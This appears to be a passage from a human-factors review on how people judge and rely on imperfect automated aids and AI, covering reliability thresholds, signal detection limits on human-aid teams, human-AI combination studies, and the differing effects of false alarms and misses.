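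*How humans evaluate AI systems for person detection in automatic train operation* (Müller, 2025) compared misses of easy and hard targets in a setting closer to real use. In the first of three experiments, 33 people viewed 48 sequences of ten images showing people near railway tracks. Red highlights marked everyone an AI had supposedly detected, but Müller had placed the highlights by hand. After each sequence, participants rated the AI's performance from 0 to 100. Some misses were plausible because the person was tiny, partly hidden, low in contrast or in an unusual posture, while others were implausible because the person was in plain sight.

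The average rating was 95.0 when the AI detected everyone, 66.2 after plausible misses and 53.9 after implausible ones. Even missing someone who was hard to see lowered the rating by 29 points, and missing someone obvious lowered it by another 12. Müller found that the average was still only about 70 for plausible misses where the people were hardest to see. Participants commonly started from full marks and subtracted points for mistakes. They gave no extra credit when the AI detected fifteen people instead of one. This would be expected if people took perfect performance for granted.

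Ratings did not follow the amount of error closely either. They were higher when the AI missed someone in two of the ten images (68.9), but about as low when it missed them in three (55.5) as in all ten (57.8). Danger made the largest difference. Among the plausible misses, the average rating was 36.3 when the missed person was on the tracks close to the train and 81.9 when the person was far away and off the tracks. Participants seem to have judged the AI partly on how well it would prevent a collision, even though an instruction video had told them that it could not assess danger and only had to detect people.

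The 12-point gap is harder to interpret because people who are hard to see tend to be further away, which gives a train more time to brake. In many of the implausible misses, the AI also lost a person it had already detected, which several participants complained about in written comments. Some of the penalty may therefore have been for danger or inconsistency rather than for missing something easy. Danger may also explain why a second group of 33 rated false alarms (78.8) above misses (65.3), since the two ratings did not differ when the person or object was further from the train.

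### The jagged frontier

Modern AI fails at some tasks that people find easy and succeeds at some that people find hard, a pattern researchers call the jagged frontier. *Effects of Generative AI Errors on User Reliance Across Task Difficulty* (Anthis, Cha and colleagues, 2026) cites language models that miscounted the letters in common words but could summarise vast amounts of text. If people respond to such AI as they did to Madhavan and colleagues' aid, they will avoid using it for hard tasks that it does well.

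Anthis and colleagues tested this with 577 US adults and a tool that draws diagrams from written instructions. Participants watched the tool attempt ten diagrams, ranging from three boxes in a row to seven boxes with a fork. They predicted each result and earned ten cents for each correct guess. The tool failed on one, three or five of the ten diagrams. The failures were on the simplest diagrams in half of the conditions and on the most complex in the rest. Participants then saw a summary of the tool's record.

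Next, they bid for the chance to use the tool on new diagrams, writing the instructions themselves. They earned 50 cents for each success. For each diagram, the computer drew a random price. Participants who bid at least that much paid the drawn price and used the tool. The others did not get to use it. The best bid under this rule is exactly what a try is worth, so someone who thinks the tool will succeed with probability *p*, and who cares only about average winnings, should bid 50 cents × *p*. The table compares the average bids with the bids that the tool's record would justify if its success rate stayed the same.

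| Errors seen in ten tasks | Average bid | Bid justified by the record | Success rate implied by the bid |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $0.27 | $0.45 | 54% |
| 3 | $0.24 | $0.35 | 48% |
| 5 | $0.21 | $0.25 | 42% |

Participants bid less as errors increased, and both drops were statistically significant (p = 0.009 and p = 0.028). But bids fell by only six cents, when the record would have justified a fall of 20. Bids were also below the justified amount for every tool, and furthest below it for the best one. Distrust could explain the low bids, but so could participants' doubts about their own ability to write good instructions, or a dislike of gambling.

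Anthis and colleagues expected errors on easy tasks to lower bids more than errors on hard tasks, because errors on easy tasks are surprising and make a tool seem unpredictable. The average bid was $0.23 after errors on easy tasks and $0.25 after errors on hard ones, but the difference was not significant (p = 0.161). It also did not grow when people saw several errors instead of one. Another planned test found that three errors on easy tasks lowered bids at least as much as five on hard tasks, within a margin of five cents. This is weak evidence, because going from one error to five lowered bids by only six cents.

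Participants who rarely or never read or watched anything about AI did react to easy errors. Among those who saw five errors, bids were significantly lower if the errors were on easy tasks. After five easy errors, they also bid nine cents less than people who followed the subject more. Anthis and colleagues found this in an exploratory analysis, so it needs to be replicated. This may be because people who know little about AI expect it to have the same difficulties as a person, while others have learned that it does not.

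### Why ratings and bids may differ

Müller's participants rated the AI lower for missing obvious people, but Anthis and colleagues' participants did not bid significantly less after obvious failures. One reason may be that people rate an error that has already happened, but bid according to whether they expect the tool to work next time. A person can think a mistake inexcusable and still expect it only once in ten attempts. The diagram experiment hints at this difference, because participants also answered questions, before and after, about whether AI made them more productive, and their opinion fell more after easy errors than after hard ones (p = 0.036).

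But that evidence is weak. The test was one-sided, and a two-sided test would have given a p-value of about 0.07. The bids also differed in the expected direction, and given their margin of error, the true gap could be as large as three cents, the cost of two additional errors. The experiment therefore does not show that people are indifferent to easy errors when money is involved.

Madhavan and colleagues' results are also hard to explain as a difference between opinions and behaviour, because their participants acted on their distrust by overruling the aid. But those participants could look for the target themselves, whereas people bidding for the diagram tool could not draw the diagram by hand for the same reward, so they had nothing better to switch to if they lost respect for the tool. The bidders had also just seen the tool's error rate in a summary, which may have drawn their attention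 to the number of failures rather than the kind. A failed diagram cost them at most 50 cents, while the misses that Müller's participants punished most would have killed someone.

Anthis and colleagues favour the explanation that people can accept strange errors if they can tell when to expect them. People rely on calculators without hesitation because they know what calculators can do, even though calculators are nothing like people. The diagram tool's failures followed a simple rule, and it is about as easy to learn that a tool fails on small diagrams as that it fails on large ones. Someone who had learned that the tool fails on small diagrams could bid less on those and more on large ones, and an average over all the diagrams would hide the change. Anthis and colleagues propose a further experiment in which the errors are random or depend on something inconspicuous, such as unusual characters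 in a label. They expect these unpredictable errors to reduce reliance more than errors on easy tasks do.

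## How accurate an aid must be before it helps

An aid that makes mistakes is still worth having if operators do better with it than without it. The most quoted estimate of how reliable it must be comes from a 2007 review by Wickens and Dixon, *The benefits of imperfect diagnostic automation*, which concluded that an aid less than about 70% reliable is worse than no aid. Researchers still repeat the figure, with small variations. *Decision-making efficiency with aided information* (Zhang, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) puts the threshold at 70–75%, and *Dual-Task Performance Consequences of Imperfect Alerting Associated With a Cockpit Display* (Wickens and Colcombe) puts it at about 75%.

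### Where the 70% rule comes from

Wickens and Dixon collected 20 studies of aids that detect or diagnose something. Rein, Masalonis and colleagues (2012) describe the method in *Separation Management*, a report for the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), but count 16 studies. In each study, operators could see all the information the aid used and knew that it could be wrong. The studies provided 35 comparisons between performance with and without the aid. Wickens and Dixon scored a comparison +1 if people did significantly better with the aid, −1 if they did significantly worse, and 0 if the difference was not significant. A few scored +2 or −2 because the study had tested several levels of reliability that also differed significantly from each other. Wickens and Dixon then fitted a straight line relating the scores to reliability. It crossed zero at a reliability of 70%, with a 95%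 confidence interval of 63% to 77%.

This scoring ignores how large each effect was. A trivial benefit can score +1 in a large study, and a substantial one can score 0 in a small study. Rein and colleagues therefore measured the effects themselves, as the difference between aided and unaided performance in standard deviations. They dropped seven studies, including Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh's gauge experiment, mostly because these lacked a suitable comparison with unaided performance. They added three others, which left 34 comparisons from 12 studies. Their line was:

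benefit = 7.11 × reliability − 4.64

The estimated benefit crosses zero at 65% reliability, but this is only weak support for the original rule because the estimate is so imprecise. When Rein and colleagues resampled the data a million times, the 95% confidence interval for the crossover ran from 39% to 72%. That range includes 50%, the accuracy of a coin toss on a two-way choice, so the data hardly rule out any lower threshold. Reliability accounted for only 24% of the variation in benefit, and for 13% once they removed two extreme results from one study.

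The individual results show why the fit is so poor. Aids of similar reliability had very different effects:

| Task | Reliability of the aid | Effect on performance (standard deviations) |
|---|---|---|
| Artificial visual search | 67% | +2.89 and +3.23 |
| Air traffic control, certified controllers | 67% | +0.07 |
| Controlling unmanned aircraft | 64% | −0.42 to −0.78 |
| Controlling unmanned aircraft | 80% | −0.02 and −0.33 |
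| Screening baggage, untrained volunteers | 78% | +0.61 to +2.46 |

All nine negative effects came from two studies by the same research group, which used similar flying tasks. Rein and colleagues point out that without those two studies, there would be no crossover to estimate. The 70% rule therefore mostly describes people flying simulated aircraft while an aid helps them with a secondary task.

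Rein and colleagues also looked for thresholds in hit rate, false-alarm rate and positive predictive value, but found no reliable relation between any of these and benefit. Higher false-alarm rates seemed to go with smaller benefits (p = 0.06), but the trend reversed when the researchers removed four influential results. False alarms and misses affect operators differently, but the 12 studies are too few and too varied to show how.

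The FAA wanted to know how accurate an aid must be because it was considering showing warnings from its Conflict Probe to more air traffic controllers. The program warns controllers up to 20 minutes ahead when aircraft may come too close together. In tests on recorded traffic over Washington, the best version was 96% reliable when every pair of aircraft that passed within 25 nautical miles and 4,000 feet of each other counted as a case, though many of those pairs would never have worried a controller. Its reliability was 19% when the calculation left out cases where it correctly gave no warning. The first figure is well above the threshold and the second is well below it, and the studies used to set the threshold had used a mixture of the two methods.

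### Why the threshold should vary

If operators follow an aid on some cases and their own judgement on the rest, without being able to tell when the aid is right, their accuracy with the aid will fall between its accuracy and their unaided accuracy. The aid will therefore help only if it is more accurate than they are. It would have to be right on more than 60% of cases to help a novice who is right on 60%, and on more than 95% to help an expert who is right on 95%. Operators who can tell good advice from bad, or who give poor advice little weight, can benefit from a less accurate aid. Rein and colleagues made a similar point about their own sample, noting that most participants were not experts, so an aid had plenty of room to help. Experienced air traffic controllers already perform well, and even an aid that is right 80% or 90% of the time might hinder them.

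The break-even point also depends on what researchers count as a benefit. *Effects of System Reliability on Workload and Performance in Image Recognition Tasks*, by Xu, Ma and colleagues, estimated it at about 55% for a vehicle-recognition task. Their aid made people faster but not more accurate overall, and an aid that saves effort may be worth using even if it is too unreliable to improve anyone's answers. Zhang and colleagues had students sort shapes into circles and ellipses, alone or with an aid that was right on 82% or 50% of trials. With the 50% aid, which was close to Xu and Ma's break-even point, students answered more slowly than with no aid, although its advice was worthless and they could have ignored it.

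Workload can raise or lower the accuracy an aid needs before it helps. People who are busy with something else do the aided task worse on their own, so a less accurate aid can still improve their performance. But they also have less time to check the aid, so they are more likely to act on its errors. The aid may also add work, since someone has to investigate its alarms. In both studies where Rein and colleagues found harm, the aided task was one of several and not the most important.

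When the events an aid detects are rare, its overall reliability is a poor guide to its usefulness. A hypothetical aid checks 1,000 parts, of which 50 are faulty. It catches 45 of the faulty parts but also gives false alarms on 285 of the 950 sound ones. Its reliability is 71%, barely above the supposed threshold, and 86% of its alarms are false. Yet an inspector who examined only the 330 flagged parts would see nine-tenths of the faults while checking a third of the batch. In one visual-search study in Rein and colleagues' sample, only 23% of a similar aid's alarms were true, but the aid improved performance by between one and two standard deviations.

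When the event an aid detects is rare, most of its alarms can be false even if the aid rarely errs. The best versions of Conflict Probe caught about 91% of conflicts and gave false alarms on only 3.5% of other encounters. But only about one encounter in a hundred was a conflict, so about four in five of their alerts were false.

### The most that a person and an aid can achieve

Signal detection theory shows how much an aid could help someone who used it perfectly. Suppose the person and the aid each reduce their evidence about a case to a number, such as how faulty a part looks, with a sensitivity of d′h for the human and d′a for the aid. The person adds the two numbers together and gives each a weight. If the errors are independent, meaning that the aid is no more likely to be misled by a part that misleads the person, some of the random error in the two numbers cancels out. The best weights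 are proportional to d′h and d′a, and the sensitivity of the team is then:

d′team = √(d′h² + d′a²)

For example, if d′h is 1.0 and d′a is 1.5, the team's d′ is √(1.00 + 2.25), or 1.80. When faulty and sound parts are equally common and neither the person nor the aid is biased towards either answer, these values correspond to 69% correct for the person, 77% for the aid and 82% for the team. The weights need not be exact. If the person counted both numbers equally, the team's d′ would be 1.77, or 81% correct.

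By this formula, any aid that performs better than chance can help, because the person can give a poor aid little weight. A crossover exists only because people do not weigh advice ideally, or because using the aid takes time and attention.

The formula also assumes that the person receives the aid's number. Most aids give only a yes or a no, which does not distinguish a near-certain case from a borderline one. For this situation, Meyer and Kuchar (2020), in *Maximal benefits and possible detrimental effects of binary decision aids*, calculated the best results for many pairs of sensitivities and found a formula that fits them closely:

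d′team = √(d′h² + d′a² − 0.3 × d′h × d′a)

In the example, this gives a d′ of 1.67, or 80% correct. The team improves most on the better of the two when the person and the aid are about equally good. If both have a d′ of 1.0, the team can reach 1.3. If the aid has a d′ of 2.0 and the person 1.0, the team can reach only 2.06, so the person adds almost nothing.

Independence is a strong assumption, because people and aids often examine the same evidence. A blurred photograph may mislead both. Meyer and Kuchar warn that overlap of this kind reduces the gain. If *r* is the correlation between the errors in the two numbers, the first formula becomes:

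d′team = √[(d′h² + d′a² − 2r × d′h × d′a) / (1 − r²)]

| Correlation between errors | Team's d′ | Percent correct |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.80 | 82% |
| 0.3 | 1.61 | 79% |
| 0.5 | 1.53 | 78% |
| 0.67 | 1.50 | 77% |

A correlation of 0.3 removes more than half of the team's advantage over the aid alone. At 0.67, the ratio of the person's d′ to the aid's, the advantage disappears and the person might as well leave the decision to the aid. A skilled operator may therefore benefit more from an aid that uses different evidence than from a slightly more accurate one that uses the same evidence as the operator.

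### How far people fall short

In *Benchmarking Aided Decision Making in a Signal Detection Task*, Bartlett and McCarley (2017) compared people's performance with these ideals. In three experiments, 113 people judged whether images of orange and blue dots were mostly orange or mostly blue. The task resembled the earlier one with orange and blue pixels, but the aid's reliability stayed at 93%, and people knew this from the instructions. The aid named a colour and, in the first and third experiments, added a number for the strength of its evidence, as in "Orange 2.14". After every image, people learned whether they had been right.

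The aid raised participants' accuracy on the images from about 84% to 90%, but they would have reached 93% by copying it every time. With ideal use of its yes-or-no answers they could have reached about 95%, and with ideal use of its numbers about 96%.

Bartlett and McCarley tested seven rules people might have used. The table shows the sensitivity each rule would give in the example above, and how far the rule's prediction was from people's actual sensitivity in the three experiments combined.

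| Rule for combining the judgements | Team's d′ in the example | Predicted minus observed d′ |
|---|---|---|
| Weigh both numbers ideally | 1.80 | +1.00 |
| Weigh both numbers equally | 1.77 | +0.92 |
| Make ideal use of the aid's yes or no | 1.67 | +0.69 |
| Answer yes if either says yes | 1.56 | +0.46 |
| Always follow the better partner | 1.50 | +0.29 |
| In a disagreement, follow the aid as often as it is usually right | 1.38 | +0.11 |
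| In a disagreement, toss a coin | 1.24 | −0.27 |

People did better than they would have by tossing a coin, and about as well as if they had followed the aid in 93% of disagreements. Designers can therefore use the 93% rule to predict performance. But people were probably not following it, because they disagreed with the aid much more often than the rule implies.

Two other explanations fitted the detailed data almost equally well. In the first, people accept weaker evidence for the answer the aid has given, such as "orange", but they lower their threshold only about half as far as they should. In the second, each person follows the aid in a fixed share of disagreements, however sure they are of their own answer, and that share can be anything from none to all. Bartlett and McCarley favour the first because it describes a tendency that people share, whereas the second requires assuming they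 have none in common. An experiment could distinguish the two by testing whether people overrule the aid more often when the image is clear.

The strength numbers made no detectable difference to how much people improved, even though people could have followed the aid when its number was high and used their own judgement when it was low. Awarding points for correct answers made no clear difference either.

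If people adjust too little, they should lose most when the aid deserves the most weight. *Leaving money on the table* (2025), an experiment with 127 people, found this pattern when it varied the aid's reliability and the task's difficulty. Performance was furthest from ideal when the aid was most reliable and when the task was hardest. Better aids may still produce better decisions, but people get less of the available benefit.

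### When a 70% aid does harm

People may instead give a weak aid too much weight. In *Effects of Trust, Self-Confidence, and Feedback on the Use of Decision Automation*, Wiczorek and Meyer (2019) gave 80 students a simulated quality-control task in which they judged from the length of bars whether a product was faulty. The students worked first alone and then with an aid that was either less accurate than they were (right on 70% of products) or more accurate (right on 90%). During the main blocks, half of the students learned after each decision whether it was right.

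The table gives the sensitivities as percent correct, assuming no bias. The last column uses the method in *Online Supplement 1* to *Leaving money on the table* and assumes that the aid's errors were unrelated to the students'.

| Aid | Students alone | With aid and feedback | With aid, no feedback | Best possible with aid |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 70% reliable | 81% | 79% | 79% | 84% |
| 90% reliable | 81% | 89% | 84% | 92% |

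The 70% accurate aid significantly worsened students' performance, with or without feedback. Their break-even point was evidently above 70%, as expected, since they were right on 81% of products without an aid. The 90% accurate aid significantly improved performance only when students received feedback, and even then they did no better than if they had always followed the aid.

Wiczorek and Meyer conclude that students relied too much on the weak aid and should have ignored it, but their figures suggest that students gave it roughly the right weight on average. According to the supplement's method, the ideal shift in a person's threshold is the logarithm of the odds that the aid is right, divided by the person's own d′. For the 70% aid, this is 0.47. Students with feedback shifted their thresholds by 0.6 after a red signal and 0.5 after a green one, and those without feedback by 0.5 and 0.2.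 With shifts of this size, they should have improved slightly unless their own judgements became less accurate while they were using the aid. They may have looked at the bars less carefully because an answer was already on the screen. They may also have been tired, since the aided block came second and was more than three times as long as the unaided one.

The same students' results also test Lee and Moray's idea that people choose between automation and manual work by comparing their trust in the automation with their self-confidence. Trust after training predicted how far students later relied on the aid's green signals (r = 0.31), but self-confidence did not predict reliance. Wiczorek and Meyer suspect that people treat an aid as a teammate and feel they should both take some of its advice and contribute something themselves, regardless of how good the aid is.

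This would explain Meyer and Kuchar's finding in earlier experiments that people gave too much weight to worthless aids and too little to good ones. Their calculations show that these mistakes matter most when the person and the aid differ widely in ability. Ignoring a weak aid does little harm, but trusting it too much can lower a good operator's performance towards the aid's. With a strong aid, the greater harm comes from trusting it too little.

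### People working with AI

Research on AI shows a similar gap between helping a person and making the best possible team. In *When combinations of humans and AI are useful*, Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024) analysed 106 experiments from 2020 to mid-2023 that measured people alone, AI alone and the two together. In October 2026 the same researchers published a successor, *AutoAnalysis*, which covers only generative AI, the kind that produces text or images. AI agents searched the literature and extracted the data from 420 papers, almost none of which were in the earlier analysis. The table gives the average effects in standard deviations.

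| Comparison | Experiments from 2020–2023 | Generative AI, 2026 analysis |
|---|---|---|
| Person with AI, against person alone | +0.64 | +0.53 |
| Person with AI, against the better of the two alone | −0.23 | −0.35 |

People working with AI did better than people working alone, but on average worse than whichever of the two was better alone. Chance explains a little of this shortfall, because picking the higher of two measured scores favours the partner that happened to do well that day. This makes the standard slightly too high when the two are closely matched. The second row of the 2026 analysis is also based on only 171 comparisons, against 1,955 for the first, because few of these experiments tested the AI alone. Vaccaro and colleagues checked only 30 papers themselves at each stage of the automated work. Still, two largely separate sets of experiments showed the same pattern.

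The averages in the 2024 analysis combine two very different results. When the AI was better than the person, the combination performed 0.54 standard deviations worse than the AI alone. When the person was better, the combination performed 0.46 standard deviations better than the person alone, so the weaker AI helped, unlike Wiczorek and Meyer's 70% aid. An aid therefore does not have to be more accurate than its user, provided the user can tell when to follow it.

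Vaccaro and colleagues illustrate this with a pair of tasks from one study by Cabrera and others, in which the AI was 73% accurate at both:

| Task | Person alone | AI alone | Together | At least one right, if errors are independent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Detecting fake hotel reviews | 55% | 73% | 69% | 88% |
| Classifying pictures of birds | 81% | 73% | 90% | 95% |

The last column is the accuracy a team would reach if it always chose the right answer when either partner had it. People came close to that on the birds. They were barely better than chance on the hotel reviews without the AI. They gained 14 points with its help but would have gained 18 by following it every time. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task are also good at judging when the AI is wrong. That is plausible, but nobody varied people's skill experimentally, and birds differ from hotel reviews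 in other ways. Some participants also saw how accurate the AI was on the type of case they were judging. A rule based on reliability alone would rate both systems the same.

The pattern also means that a more accurate AI does not guarantee a better team. In Fabrizio Dell'Acqua's experiment with recruiters, those who had the better AI made less accurate assessments than those who had the worse one.

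The type of task and how it is divided also seem to matter. In the 2024 analysis, the average shortfall came from tasks in which people chose between fixed options. Tasks in which they created something, such as text or images, showed a small gain over the better partner (+0.19) that could easily be chance. The 2026 analysis found better results when people and AI handled different parts of a task. Both analyses compare experiments that also differ in other ways, so these differences may have other causes and need to be tested directly.

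Feedback may also affect whether an aid helps. A re-analysis of the 74 papers behind the 2024 results, *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy*, found that most of the studies gave participants little chance to learn how good the AI was. There was tentative evidence that human–AI combinations did better in studies that told people the outcomes. Studies that gave both feedback and explanations of the AI's advice showed a gain over the human or the AI alone, whichever was better, while those that gave explanations without feedback showed a loss. This fits Wiczorek and Meyer's result with the 90% aid. But Bartlett and McCarley's participants learned the outcome of every trial and still did worse than the aid, so feedback alone is unlikely to be enough.

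### Breast cancer screening

A large Swedish trial shows that AI can help even experts in ordinary medical practice. Gommers and colleagues published the full results in *The Lancet* in January 2026. The trial randomly assigned about 106,000 women to have their mammograms read either with AI support or by two radiologists without AI, the standard method. In the AI group, a program scored each mammogram for risk and marked suspicious areas for the radiologists. One radiologist read the mammograms with lower scores, and two read those with the highest.

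In one trial, screening with AI detected 80.5% of cancers, compared with 73.8% without it, and did not produce more false alarms. The remaining cancers, which were found between screenings, were 12% less common in the AI group, but this difference was not statistically significant. Earlier results from the trial showed that radiologists had 44% less reading to do with AI.

The trial compared whole ways of working, so it cannot separate the benefit of the marks from the benefit of giving risky mammograms a second reader. It also had no group in which the AI decided alone, so it shows that radiologists did better with the program than without it, but not whether they did better than the program would have alone. The comparison with current practice is more useful to a screening service deciding whether to adopt AI support, and the service could not have predicted the result from any reliability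 threshold.

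## False alarms and misses have different effects

The two imaginary aids that check 200 gauge readings are both right 85% of the time, but most of Aid A's errors are false alarms and most of Aid B's are misses. When Aid A signals, there is a fault 79% of the time (its positive predictive value), and when it is silent, the gauge is healthy 94% of the time (its negative predictive value). Aid B's positive predictive value is 94% and its negative predictive value is 79%.

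### Compliance and reliance

Joachim Meyer argued in papers from 2001 and 2004 that operators respond differently to an alarm and to its silence. A compliant operator drops other work and turns to the problem as soon as the alarm sounds. A reliant operator, in the narrow sense, gives full attention to other tasks while the alarm is silent, assuming that it will sound if anything goes wrong.

Meyer's distinction implies that false alarms should reduce compliance, so operators of an aid like A will respond slowly to its alarms or ignore them. Misses should reduce reliance, so operators of an aid like B will keep checking the gauges themselves and do their other work less well. Both responses would be sensible, because a false alarm is evidence about how far to trust the alarms but little evidence about how far to trust the aid when it is silent.

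### The drone experiments

Dixon and Wickens (2006), in *Automation Reliability in Unmanned Aerial Vehicle Control*, tested this in two experiments with 32 and 24 participants, some of them licensed pilots. Participants flew a simulated drone through several mission legs while searching for targets and watching the drone's system gauges for failures. Schuler (2024), in *Navigating Imperfect Automation*, describes the four conditions. One group had no alarm on the gauges, one had a perfect alarm, and two had alarms that were 67% reliable, with ten correct alarms and either five false alarms or five misses.

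The results largely fitted the prediction. Participants did worse on the gauges when the automation gave false alarms, and worse on the other tasks when it had misses. Dixon and Wickens concluded that the two effects were relatively independent. But there were signs that false alarms affected the other tasks too, and the experiments were not sensitive enough to establish whether they did.

Where operators look is a more direct measure. Wickens, Dixon and colleagues tracked the eyes of student pilots in a similar simulation, with 39 participants and ten system failures (*Pilot Dependence on Imperfect Diagnostic Automation in Simulated UAV Flights*, 2005). One alarm raised three false alarms and missed one failure, while another raised one false alarm and missed three.

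| | No alarm | Perfect alarm | Mostly false alarms | Mostly misses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Share of time looking at the gauges in quiet periods | 13.0% | 5.7% | 11.3% | 18.6% |
| Delay before looking at the gauges in busy periods | 19 s | 4.5 s | 16 s | 4.0 s |
| Failures detected in busy periods | 92% | 100% | 42% | 58% |

Pilots with the miss-prone alarm looked at the gauges within seconds when it sounded, but watched them most closely while it was silent. Pilots whose alarm mostly gave false alarms took 16 seconds to look, almost as long as pilots with no alarm took after a failure began. They then examined the gauges for about 7.5 seconds longer than the perfect-alarm group before responding. Each failure lasted 30 seconds, so many ended before the pilot reported them. When pilots were busy, both imperfect alarms were worse than having no alarm.

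The false-alarm group also looked at the gauges about twice as much as the perfect-alarm group when no alarm had sounded. Wickens and colleagues suspected that false alarms had made pilots distrust the whole system. However, this group's alarm had also missed a failure, so some extra checking was reasonable.

Dixon, Wickens and McCarley removed this ambiguity in *On The Independence of Compliance and Reliance* (a 2006 technical report, published as a journal article in 2007) by exposing each group to only one type of error. The 32 students used a joystick to keep a drifting target centred. They also had to read a gauge that was deliberately difficult, because its value was spread over two scales and the safe range changed on every trial. After practice, they completed 80 trials of 30 seconds each, half of them with a failure. The false-alarm aid sounded on all 40 failures and on 32 of the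 40 trials without one. The miss-prone aid sounded on only eight of the 40 failures and never gave a false alarm. Both aids were right on 60% of trials.

The experimenters told students which type of error to expect. Those whose aid gave false alarms could therefore ignore the gauge until an alarm sounded, and those whose aid tended to miss events could believe every alarm.

| | No alarm | Perfect alarm | False alarms only | Misses only |
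|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity to failures (d′) | 3.03 | 3.20 | 2.04 | 2.61 |
| Response time, all failures | 0.82 s | 0.42 s | 1.91 s | 0.88 s |
| Response time after a true alarm | | 0.41 s | 1.69 s | 0.37 s |

False alarms reduced compliance, but misses did not. Students whose aid was prone to false alarms took about four times as long to respond to a true alarm, and they agreed with only 35% of the false ones. Students with the miss-prone aid responded to its alarms as fast as students with the perfect one.

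False alarms also reduced reliance, which Meyer's distinction does not predict. Dixon and colleagues measured how far students let the joystick target drift in the first seconds of each trial, before any failure or alarm. The average error was 243 with the false-alarm aid and 182 with the miss-prone one, while the groups with a perfect alarm or no alarm averaged between 98 and 131. Students were evidently looking at the gauge when they didn't need to. Both false alarms and misses harmed the joystick task, but the difference between them was not significant, so the experiment does not show that false alarms harmed it more.

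Dixon and colleagues offer three explanations. Frequent alarms may be distracting. People may also notice false alarms more than misses, and come to think of the system as unreliable. Or students may have studied the gauge to be ready for the next alarm. Preparing would have made sense, because the aid sounded on 72 of the 80 trials and each trial had a new safe range to work out. But any preparation did not make the group quicker, since they responded more slowly than students with no alarm.

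### Are false alarms worse than misses?

Dixon and colleagues concluded that false alarms do more harm overall, but other experiments have had conflicting results. In Wickens and Colcombe's study of a cockpit traffic alert, student pilots had to detect aircraft on a collision course while doing a tracking task. In one experiment the alert missed ten conflicts and gave ten false alarms in 80 encounters, and in another it missed four and gave 16 false alarms. Pilots complied less with the second alert, but they judged conflicts more accurately and did better at the tracking task.

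One difference between the studies is how often alarms were true: 72% of the time in Wickens and Colcombe's second experiment, compared with 56% for Dixon and colleagues' false-alarm aid. That aid sounded on nine trials in ten, so its alarms gave students very little information. Accepting some extra false alarms to avoid misses may help operators, but accepting far more may leave them worse off than with no alarm. However, Wickens and Colcombe compared two separate experiments, so something other than the threshold may have contributed to their result.

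Task difficulty also matters. In *Imperfect Diagnostic Automation*, Wickens, Dixon and Johnson (2006) gave drone operators an aid for a very difficult search for military targets, and it helped even at 60% reliability. But when the experimenters asked operators to prioritize the aided task, an aid prone to false alarms made the combined performance worse.

People sometimes react more strongly to misses than to false alarms. Schuler describes a 2010 experiment by Gérard and Manzey in which participants ran a simulated chemical plant. When the share of alarms that were true fell from 90% to 70%, participants acted on alarms without checking about 25% less often. When the share of silences that were correct fell from 98% to 93%, they also accepted silences without checking about 25% less often. Gérard and Manzey thought participants were especially keen to avoid missing something. Across all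 these results, neither type of error consistently has the larger effect.

### One kind of trust or two

These experiments bear on whether operators have a single level of trust in an alarm. In a one-process account, they do, and it determines both how fast they respond to alarms and how closely they watch when the alarm is silent. Every error lowers this trust, but false alarms could do more damage than misses because they are easier to notice. An operator who checks a false alarm learns of the error at once, but may never discover a miss. In a two-process account, operators have separate levels of trust in the alarm's signals and in its silences. Chancey and Handley, in *Trust and the Compliance–Reliance Paradigm*, call these trust in signals and trust in non-signals.

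Dixon and colleagues found that false alarms harm both compliance and reliance, which seems to favour a single underlying process. They also found that misses leave compliance intact, which seems to favour two processes, but they acknowledge that neither finding is decisive. Even if a single level of trust governed both behaviours, misses might lower it enough to make people glance at the gauge but not enough to slow their response to an alarm.

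A stronger test, called state-trace analysis, plots compliance against reliance, with one point for each of several aids. If both depend on a single level of trust and rise with it, the points must lie on one rising curve. Two aids could not lie on the same rising curve if one produced more compliance but less reliance than the other. *Examining single- and multiple-process theories of trust in automation* (2009) used this test.

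In the eye-tracking experiment, pilots with the miss-prone alarm complied more than the false-alarm group, looking at the gauges 12 seconds sooner, and relied less, watching the gauges more when the alarm was silent. A single process could not produce this pattern, but each group had only about ten pilots, so the evidence is only suggestive. In a separate experiment, people searched images for enemy targets while researchers varied the aid's reliability and type of error. Those results also fitted only a model with more than one process.

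Compliance and reliance are not fully independent, however. In a 2014 experiment by Meyer and colleagues, compliance depended only on the share of alarms that were true, as it should. But reliance, which should have depended only on the share of silences that were correct, also depended on the share of alarms that were true. Dixon and colleagues found the same asymmetry. By contrast, Schuler found that people adjusted to alarms and to silences separately. In that study, 125 students each used one of five imperfect aids for detecting threats and received feedback after each of 100 trials. The immediate feedback may have helped them treat alarms and silences separately.

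Chancey and Handley propose that trust affects behaviour only when operators face an obvious choice and some risk. Operators face such a choice when an alarm sounds, but usually not when it is silent. If they are right, trust may explain compliance better than it explains reliance, which may depend more on habit and on how busy the operator is.

Designers often set a low alarm threshold so that operators don't have to watch for misses. But if false alarms also make operators watch more closely, a low threshold leaves operators less free to do other work than its low miss rate would suggest.

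### Why most alarms for rare events are false

In Dixon and colleagues' experiment, half the trials contained a failure. Real alarms mostly look for much rarer events, which is why most of Conflict Probe's alerts were false. If a detector's hit rate is H, its false-alarm rate is F and the base rate is B, then:

positive predictive value = (H × B) / [(H × B) + F × (1 − B)]

The table applies this to 100,000 cases and a detector with a 95% hit rate and a 5% false-alarm rate.

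| How often cases are real | True alarms | False alarms | Share of alarms that are true | Share of silences that are correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 2 | 47,500 | 2,500 | 95% | 95% |
| 1 in 100 | 950 | 4,950 | 16% | 99.95% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 95 | 4,995 | 2% | 99.995% |

The detector is right on 95% of all cases in every row. As real cases become rarer, it is more often right when it stays silent, but its alarms become almost always false. In the last row, an operator would investigate 53 false alarms for every true one.

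A stricter threshold reduces false alarms but makes the detector miss more real cases. The hit and false-alarm rates above correspond to a d′ of 3.29, which is very good. Even so, to make half the alarms true when one case in 1,000 is real, the designer would have to raise the threshold until the false-alarm rate was 0.05%, and the detector would then miss half of the real cases. A designer can avoid this trade-off only by improving the detector's sensitivity or by using it on cases that are more likely to be real.

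People often get this calculation wrong. *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* (von Felten, Schöning and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a mammogram that detects 80% of breast cancers and gives a false alarm for 10% of healthy women. If 1% of the women screened have cancer, only about 7% of those with a positive result have it. Even physicians sometimes answer 80%. This mistake is an example of base-rate neglect, the tendency to give too little weight to how common something is when judging a particular case.

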